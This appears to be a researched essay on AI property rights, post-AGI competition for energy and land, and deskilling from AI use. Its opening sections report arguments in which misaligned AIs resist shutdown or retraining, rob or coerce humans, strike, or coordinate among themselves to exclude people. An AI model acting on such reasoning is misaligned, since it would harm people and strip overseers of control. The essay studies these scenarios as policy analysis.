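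In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, objects that AIs could rob only those who do no work. Assadi replies that the working AIs would expect to become useless themselves one day. If the most capable AIs did not expect this, he thinks the weaker ones might still strike or demand higher pay after seeing what happened to people. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple work.

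Filan also worries about a chain reaction, since property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to rob people. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks other AIs might step in to protect the system. He guesses that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or slavery would be 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

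### Turning a fight into trade

AIs currently have no property rights, and the company that makes an AI owns it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this arrangement would push people and capable, misaligned AIs towards war. A company has strong reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has strong reason to resist. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed.

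| What people do | What AIs do | Payoffs without AI rights (people, AIs) | Payoffs with AI rights (people, AIs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Attack | Don't attack | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
| Don't attack | Attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Don't attack | Don't attack | 3,000, 3,000 | Over 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

In a model of conflict between people and AIs without rights, people get 5,000 if they attack peaceful AIs and 3,000 if they leave them alone. If the AIs are hostile, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. A treaty wouldn't help, because the victim of a successful attack would have no court to turn to. But a court could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after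 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a simple right not to be switched off would have the same effect, because it would benefit AIs at people's expense. People would have a reason to take it back later, and AIs would know this. Trade makes both sides richer, so both have a reason to keep trading.

Even with trade, war remains possible. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, since 1,000 is more than nothing. Let *V* be the total value of trading and *p* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice only if

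*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

With 1,667 deals, *V* is 5,001, and each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will choose peace. With 2,000 deals, each has to be only 50% sure. Salib and Goldstein accept that the two sides would have to coordinate on peace, and they suggest that granting the rights would itself signal that people intended to trade.

The model also depends on how long people will have something to sell. Suppose each side values a deal in the next round at a fraction *δ* of a deal now. Endless trade is then worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if *δ* is below 0.9994, no number of deals would be enough. A chance of more than 0.06% per round that human work would become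 worthless has the same effect. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but AIs that expected people to become useless soon would have much less reason to keep trading with them.

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to offer. They expect comparative advantage to delay this, perhaps for a long time. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human work having any value, so it is more relevant to people who live entirely on what they own.

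There is some evidence that trade keeps peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each group had things the other wanted.

If AIs had the right to keep their wages, companies might not pay to build them. Assadi suggests that a company could train its AI to hand over its wages, or that the law could entitle the company to a share. Filan replies that anyone who could reliably train an AI to give its money away could probably also train it to be safe in other ways. Assadi partly agrees, but he expects the values of later generations of AI to drift, and he wants property law in place before that happens.

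### What a greedy superintelligence would leave

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) assumes a machine that doesn't care about people but wants zinc, which they own. If a government can punish theft without losing too much in the process, the machine buys the zinc. If the machine is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only some of the zinc, because people could otherwise move to a rival that steals less.

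If people can't leave either, Thompson expects the machine to behave like a sensible dictator. Suppose that seizing everything would bring it 100 this year but only 10 a year from then on, because people would stop producing more than they needed. A moderate tax would bring 30 every year. After 20 years, the tax would have raised 600 and the seizure only 290. In general, taxing is better if

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*),

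where *S* is the first year's loot, *s* the loot in later years and *T* the yearly tax. Here that is 70/90, so the machine would choose the tax if it valued next year's income at 78% or more of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

Even a machine that had only one chance to steal might hold back. People could refuse to produce zinc for it until it paid them in advance, since it can't steal what doesn't exist yet. Thompson takes this idea from a study of how traders dealt with bandits in precolonial Africa. He concludes that a machine would confiscate everything only if it was impatient and nobody could punish or escape it.

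Thompson's dictator spares people because they produce something it wants, so the model gives little reason to expect that people who are no longer needed would be spared. If machines ran the zinc mines and people only owned them, seizing the mines wouldn't reduce their output, and the machine would lose nothing by taking everything at once. Being useful wouldn't guarantee people a good life either, since Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to a slave-owner who looks after slaves only to keep them productive.

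### A city governed by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they compare an AI that takes human property to a farmer who takes eggs from his hens. The farmer's neighbours don't conclude that he will rob them too. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

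Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when or how this arrangement would end, but they expect the humans would eventually hold nearly all the power. They think human ownership of a world full of superintelligent machines would be just as unstable.

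This argument is more convincing about control than about ownership. A baby can't defend or even understand a fortune she inherits, but she usually still has it when she grows up, because adults manage it under rules that courts enforce. Adults have their own reasons to keep those rules, since they were all babies once and many have children. It also matters how much the weaker party owns. The humans would soon tire of running a city for mice, but they might leave a small nature reserve alone for centuries.

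Assadi doubts that AIs could verify one another so easily. Neural networks are opaque, even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in an AI that several had built together. If AIs still had to judge each other by past behaviour, an AI that robbed people might lose the others' trust. But the others might object no more than a farmer's neighbours object to his taking eggs from his hens, so Assadi's argument also depends on AIs seeing people as owners of the same kind as themselves.

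Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that economists usually change a few numbers and assume that the basic structure of society stays the same, which makes most of their models of a post-AGI world irrelevant or misleading. For example, Trammell and Patel's global tax on capital depends on governments that can still collect it, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on courts that will rule against AIs. A model that assumes these institutions will survive can't be evidence that they will, though Kulveit's argument doesn't show that they would collapse.

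### Weaker owners in the past

British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803. The island's Aboriginal people had been cut off from the Australian mainland for about 12,000 years and had much simpler technology than the settlers. The settlers turned their hunting grounds into sheep pasture, and by the early 1830s violence and disease had killed most of them. The colonial government removed about 200 survivors to Flinders Island. Many more died there, but the Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today.

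Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the stronger side's interest. He attributes this to the huge gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system, and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last reason is doubtful, since George Arthur, who governed the colony during the fighting, later called it a fatal error not to have made a treaty at the start. The settlers went on respecting each other's land titles. As Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, robbing the Tasmanians doesn't seem to have made the settlers afraid that they would be robbed next.

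The Cherokees had much more legal protection. They made treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and wrote a constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. The army drove them out in 1838 anyway, and thousands died. Assadi argues that expelling them was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the wars that followed were costly. He may be right, but if machines made the same mistake, people would still lose their property.

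The law can fail to protect even full members of a legal system. In 1942, the US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and many lost their farms, homes and businesses. Other Americans kept working and investing, apparently without much fear for their own property. In 1988, Congress apologised and awarded each survivor $20,000.

Conquerors often left the weaker side with more than this. Assadi points out that the Spanish made Aztec royals into nobles, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But he also says the Spanish did this because it made Mexico easier to govern. Machines that could govern without human help would not have that reason.

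The Amish are a more hopeful example. There are about 400,000 of them, mostly in the United States. They avoid much modern technology and refuse to fight, and the American economy would barely change if they stopped working. Even so, the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Wisconsin couldn't make them keep their children in school after the eighth grade. The Amish own their farms under the same law as everyone else, and many other religious groups rely on the freedoms that protect the Amish, so an attack on them would worry a lot of people. They also have neighbours who like them, and machines might have no similar feeling toward people.

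The law hasn't protected the Amish from rising land prices. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, land has become so expensive that many Amish families have given up farming or moved away. Machines could similarly respect every human's property rights and still outbid anyone who needed to buy or rent land.

Pensioners do well partly because they vote, partly because their children care about them, and partly because workers expect to grow old themselves and so have a selfish reason to keep pensions going. If machines didn't care about people or let them vote, only the third reason could still protect people, and it would require the machines to expect something like old age.

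### When the protection would hold

A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear and no need for a property system. Assadi accepts this but thinks such an AI is unlikely to emerge. To pull far ahead quickly, an AI would probably have to improve its own software in a runaway process. That could happen if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. He thinks the historical evidence makes this condition about as likely as not to hold, but puts the chance of a runaway at only 5–10%, because the AI would have to manage without much new hardware or outside data.

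Salib and Goldstein also note that even millions of copies of the first AGI might act as one decision-maker if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. The copies would then have no more reason to fear each other than a single AI has to fear itself.

AIs with different goals might protect everyone's property if they expected newer models to surpass them. Filan finds it plausible that progress would keep making older AIs obsolete, but he points out that designers could make AIs easier to upgrade than human brains. An AI that could keep improving without losing its goals might never need that protection. Even AIs that expected to become obsolete might prefer a rule that protected only obsolete AIs.

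Whether they could get away with that rule depends on how easily they could exclude people. Robbing people might not be worthwhile if it alarmed other AIs or started a strike. People might also be able to fight back. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so it should accept any peace that gives it more.

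The weaker people are, the less they could keep in such a bargain. If AIs were 99% sure of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources, they would expect to get about 98% of the original resources by fighting, and would choose peace only if people settled for less than about 2%. That share could still provide a good living if the economy had grown enormously. But if the AIs were certain to win and war would destroy nothing, the threat of war would not protect any of people's share.

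Rights for AIs would therefore do the most good before machines became that strong. Salib and Goldstein expect these rights to matter mainly for AIs that people can't reliably control but that would still risk a lot by fighting. They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous to people could lose legal protection for its property and contracts. These duties would be harder to enforce as AIs grew richer, and Assadi expects AIs to eventually own most of the world's property, whether or not people adopt his proposal.

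## How scarce would energy, land and computing power be?

Even machines that respected everyone's property could outbid people for electricity, farmland and building plots. How soon this would threaten anyone's survival depends on how much energy and land there is and how fast a machine economy would grow.

### Twelve or thirteen doublings

World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the figure at 655 exajoules, or about 21 TW, as reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026).

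Earth absorbs far more than this from the Sun. On average it takes in about 240 watts per square metre, writes Lindsey (2009), in *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, published by NASA. Over the whole surface, that comes to about 122,000 TW. If people now use 20 TW, then

122,000 / 20 ≈ 6,100 ≈ 2¹²·⁶,

so energy use could double 12 times and stay below the sunlight that Earth absorbs, but a 13th doubling would take it above.

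Starting from 2026, world energy use would match the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 2039 if it doubled every year, in 2089 if it doubled every five years, and in 2340 if it doubled every 25 years. Even doubling every 25 years means growth of 2.8% a year, compared with the 1.7% the Energy Institute reported for 2025.

The fastest growth estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories. If factories could also build machines to do the workers' jobs, owners could reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that output would then double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or closer to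 once every two years without fossil fuels.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure with a cruder method in *The Industrial Explosion*. American manufacturers take about two years to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

These are estimates of what an economy could do once machines did all the physical work and their owners reinvested most of the proceeds. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder also expects a slower start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

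### Heat and land

Energy use would cause serious trouble well before it matched absorbed sunlight, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth would warm until it radiated the extra heat away. The physicist Thomas Murphy works this out in *Limits to economic growth*. His equation simplifies to

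*T* ≈ 255 × (1 + *h*)^¼ + 33,

where *T* is Earth's average temperature in kelvins, *h* is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and 33 is the warming from greenhouse gases.

| Doublings from 20 TW | Energy use | Warming from waste heat | Year, if use doubles every year | Every 5 years | Every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 0.7°C | 2032 | 2056 | 2176 |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 2.6°C | 2034 | 2066 | 2226 |
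| 10 | 20,480 TW | 10°C | 2036 | 2076 | 2276 |
| 12.6 | 122,000 TW | 48°C | 2039 | 2089 | 2340 |

The real warming would probably be greater, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. At present, carbon dioxide has about ten times the effect of waste heat. Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He doesn't expect this to happen, but offers the calculation as proof that growth in energy use has to stop.

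The table assumes that the energy comes from fuel, nuclear reactors or space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since they mostly capture sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder designs a minimal solar power system and estimates that covering all the world's land with it would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 300 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings. A solar economy that stayed on land would therefore reach its limit at about the same level of energy use at which waste heat from the other sources would become dangerous.

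People would have little warning if the panels doubled every year, because the panels would spread from an eighth of the land to all of it in three years. Farms and pasture cover about a third of the world's land, and a machine economy that left all of it alone could still collect about 4,000 TW. It would reach its limit 0.6 of a doubling sooner than if it used all the land, which is seven months on the one-year path, three years on the five-year path and 15 years on the slowest. Sparing farmland would therefore make little difference to the machines while they were growing, but once they had stopped, it would permanently leave them with a third less power than they could otherwise collect on land.

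Minerals seem less likely to set the limit. Binder's system would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW. A 1,000 TW version would need 884 million tonnes of copper, out of known reserves of 980 million. But he thinks producers could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Mining is also only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much.

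Energy supply could potentially double in less than a year. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder estimates that very thin panels designed to last one year, together with their power lines and storage, could do so in about ten days. He finds that energy supply could double within weeks, even allowing for the factories. Other industries, such as chipmaking, might not keep up.

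### Growth beyond Earth

The Sun's total output is about three billion times what Earth absorbs, enough for another 31 doublings. An economy that doubled every year would use all of it by about 2070, and one that doubled every five years by about 2250. Growth would then have to slow down because the stars are so far apart. As a commenter on *The industrial explosion* pointed out on the Alignment Forum, the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while reproduction is exponential. A fleet that had spread at a constant speed for 100 years would reach only 3% more space in the next year, but the machines aboard could double in that time.

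Moving machines into space would still help people on Earth, because computers in orbit don't heat the oceans or take up land. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes a study by Armstrong and Sandberg which found that humanity could launch a project to settle the reachable universe within decades. However, the machines would have to build the first rockets and orbital factories from materials on Earth, and they would have a reason to leave only while moving cost less than outbidding people for resources here.

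### Workers that can be copied

More energy doesn't necessarily mean more energy for each worker. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when food became more plentiful, people would have more children until each person was as poor as before. People in rich countries escaped this because output grew faster than the population. Even the fastest-growing human populations take around 20 years to double, so they would become much richer if the economy doubled every five years.

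Digital workers wouldn't have that advantage, because copying one takes minutes and only hardware and power limit how many can run. If each needs 100 watts, doubling the power supply from one terawatt to two would support 20 billion workers instead of 10 billion, with no more power for each. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots as efficient as a human body, or about 12,000 for every person alive.

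Robin Hanson developed this idea furthest in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An "em" is a computer emulation of a person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Employers would copy the most productive ems in huge numbers, and Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Competition among them would push their wages down to roughly the cost of running them, even as the economy doubled every month or so. Ordinary people would lose their jobs, but they would start out owning much of the capital. Those with investments could become rich very quickly, while anyone without assets, insurance or charity to rely on could starve.

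Hanson's argument about emulated brains as workers also applies to any software, including AI, that can do a job and that its owner can copy. The copies' poverty may not matter if they feel nothing. People would suffer from it only if they had to buy food and shelter in the same market, where each new copy would add to the demand for energy and land.

A law could stop this process by limiting how many copies of an AI anyone may run, or by requiring the owner to give each new copy enough property to live on, but it would have to apply almost everywhere. Suppose 99% of the world economy obeyed the law and doubled every five years, while the other 1% ignored it and doubled every year. After ten years, the law-abiding economy would be four times its original size and the lawbreaking one 1,024 times, making the lawbreaking economy the larger of the two. AIs that didn't want copies of themselves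 would slow growth only if nobody else could copy them, and AIs that did want copies would soon outnumber them.

Reserving land and energy for people requires keeping machines out of the reserve, but not controlling how many machines there are. People could also own a share of the scarce resources. In the wage model with fixed land, rents rise as the number of workers grows, so landowners would gain from the same crowding that ruined tenants.

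### Competition in 2026

Machines already compete with people for some resources. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. The IEA expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3%. Their electricity use would then double in about five years, as in the middle path in the table, while the rest of the world's energy use is growing much more slowly.

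Data centers aren't yet the main reason electricity demand is rising. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, but this growth made up only about 8% of the worldwide increase in demand. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Greater efficiency hasn't stopped the growth. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

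The effect on household bills depends on where people live. According to the IEA, new demand can lower prices where power stations are partly idle, because more customers share the fixed costs, and raise them where supply is tight. PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is high. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres. That is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

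Water use is more disputed. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, as much as the country withdraws from rivers, lakes and wells in about 80 minutes. Generating their electricity used roughly 12 times that amount. Teslo cites the writer Andy Masley, who calls the water issue "fake". Teslo also suspects that complaints about water and noise often stand in for a fear that machines will make people unnecessary. The national figures support Masley, but a single large site could still strain the water supply of a dry town.

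On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Elsewhere, voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected four attempts to rezone residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters' concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), as well as pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

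Such measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have organised, so the 40 out of 41 result doesn't measure national opinion. Still, people in these towns could refuse to give up land and power, and all but nine of the 40 refusals are legally binding. Binder doubts that local refusals would stop an automated economy, because builders would move to the next state or country and make it rich.

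### Real shortages and slow construction

Most of the current trouble comes from how long construction takes and from rules about who pays, rather than from a global shortage of energy. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, which is less than a millionth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

| Resource | Why it is scarce in 2026 | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|
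| Electricity | Grid connections take years, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 | More power stations and lines, or data centres that cut their use at peak times |
| Household electricity budgets | Households may pay for capacity that data centres need | Tariffs that charge data centres for the upgrades |
| Memory chips | AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and factories can't make enough | New factories, though the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 |
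| Water | Some sites are in dry places | Other sites or other cooling methods |
| Land near homes | Nobody can make more of it | Zoning, or building elsewhere |

The rules of PJM's auctions can magnify a shortage. Every plant that wins a contract in the same area receives the same price, so when the last few plants become expensive, customers pay more for all the others too. AI also affects households through the price of memory chips. Manufacturers can make more money from memory for AI, so they have moved production away from the kind used in phones and laptops, and its price began to climb steeply in late 2025.

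In a fast-growing economy, a shortage caused by slow construction might continue after the construction ended, because demand would have kept rising. If demand doubled every year and a power station took four years to build, planners ordering stations today would have to prepare for 16 times the current demand. If they planned for less, there would still be a shortage when the stations opened. Energy prices could therefore stay high throughout the period of growth, even with plenty of sunlight unused.

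### Goods that growth can't supply

A person can eat only so much, so if output grows and food becomes cheap, everyone can have enough. Growth can't provide enough positional goods, such as lakefront houses, for everyone who wants them. If 1,000 families want the 100 houses on a lake and everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of the houses rises about tenfold and 900 families still go without. Rich people would keep competing for such houses even without competition from machines.

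Housing is partly a necessity and partly a positional good. Robots could build everyone a good home, but they couldn't put every home near the same school. Families could therefore still be priced out of popular districts, but they would lack a necessity only if they couldn't afford a plot anywhere.

Murphy doubts that necessities could keep getting cheaper in an economy that had stopped using more energy and materials. Suppose half of spending went on physical goods, and the economy kept growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, while spending on those goods stayed the same. Their share of spending would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. One person could then, he argues, afford to buy up all the food and raise the price. His argument is weak if only people are buying, since their appetite for food has a limit and farmers compete to feed them. It is stronger if machines are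 buying too, because a machine economy could always use the same land and energy to run more copies.

If energy use doubled every 25 years, it would reach only 80 TW by 2076, about 1% of what Binder's panels could supply from all the world's land. People would then compete mostly for positional goods, and with data centres for local power lines and water. If energy use doubled every five years, it would reach 1,280 TW by 2056, and supplying that from panels on the ground would take about a fifth of the world's land. Competition for farmland would then be a serious risk within the working lifetime of a child born in 2026, especially for people who rent or whose governments can't protect them.

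Yearly doubling would probably cause hardship sooner. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. People with savings or jobs in construction could do well during this boom, while people living on a fixed payment would be able to buy less. Goods would later become very cheap, until the machines began to run out of room.

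Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. A solar economy on land would have room for eight. If energy use grew in step with output, there would be about five doublings between the point where the economy could provide that standard for everyone and the point where it ran short of land. Those doublings would take about 120 years on the slowest path, 25 on the middle one and five, or roughly one term of office for a government, on the fastest. Reserving land and energy for people would be cheapest during this period.

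## Does reliance on machines wear away human ability?

Land and energy reserved for people would protect them less if only machines knew how to farm the land and run the power stations. The best-known statement of this worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whose friend had been badly hurt by one of the bombs, quoted it in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) because he thought the argument deserved an answer despite its author.

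Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions, simply because the machines' decisions would work out better. Eventually, keeping society going would require decisions too complex for any person to make. People then couldn't switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

In his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, E. M. Forster imagined how such dependence might end. Each person lives alone in an underground room, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. By the time it begins to fail, nobody understands it as a whole, and the apparatus that should repair it has broken too. Everyone dies except some outcasts on the surface.

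### Services, skills and judgements

Some kinds of dependence are much easier to undo than others. A city that gets its water from one automated plant depends on a service, and it can end that dependence by building a second plant or a large reservoir. This is expensive but straightforward as long as engineers still know how to do it.

A hospital whose surgeons operate only with robots depends on the robots for a skill its staff no longer practise. Buying ordinary instruments wouldn't help until somebody had learned to use them. That takes years, and it gets harder as the people who could teach it retire. If a profession whose members were spread evenly over 40-year careers stopped training newcomers today, half of them would still be working in 20 years and none in 40. After that, anyone who wanted the skill would have to relearn it from books, recordings and trial and error.

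If a government relies on an AI's judgement in a financial crisis and no official can tell good advice from bad, the government may never learn that it has a reason to stop. It would need an independent test of the advice, from people who understood the problem or from another machine that it had better reason to trust. Retraining people wouldn't be enough if the problem were too hard for anyone to understand.

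### Doctors who work with AI

Most of the evidence concerns deskilling, which means losing or never acquiring an ability because a machine does the task instead. The most discussed case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, whether the AI was used depended on the examination date, so the doctors still did about half their examinations without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards,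 they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. If the patients in the two periods were similar, doctors working without AI failed to find any adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. He had good reason to be cautious. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Five of the 19 doctors also accounted for most of the fall. The detection rate of these five, all women, fell from 37.5% to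 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Doctors with an unusually high rate in one quarter tend to have a more ordinary one in the next, whatever equipment they use.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in unassisted detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so if the doctors did get worse, they mostly missed the less dangerous growths.

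A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
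|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI phase than before it, but the trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

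Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Doctors used to AI help may search less carefully on days without it, then recover once they know it isn't coming back. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was helping them, which fits this explanation.

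Other research is more encouraging still. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, though it compared only six people. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a "reassuring signal". Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so this result too could hide a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

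### Learning with a machine that knows the answer

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths problems and then took a test without help. Students who practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on the test.

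A third group used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, these students solved 127% more practice problems than those who worked alone and did about equally well on the test. The hints prevented the harm, but the students didn't learn more than those who worked alone. A teacher who saw only the practice problems would have thought both chatbots worked very well.

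The harm extends beyond schoolchildren. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results while they had it, but without it they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who'd had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that matters because programmers increasingly have to check code written by AI. The AI group finished the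 tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could have been due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the screens and found that results depended on how people used the assistant.

| How they worked | Programmers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
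| Had the AI fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Worked without AI | 26 | About 25 minutes | 67% |

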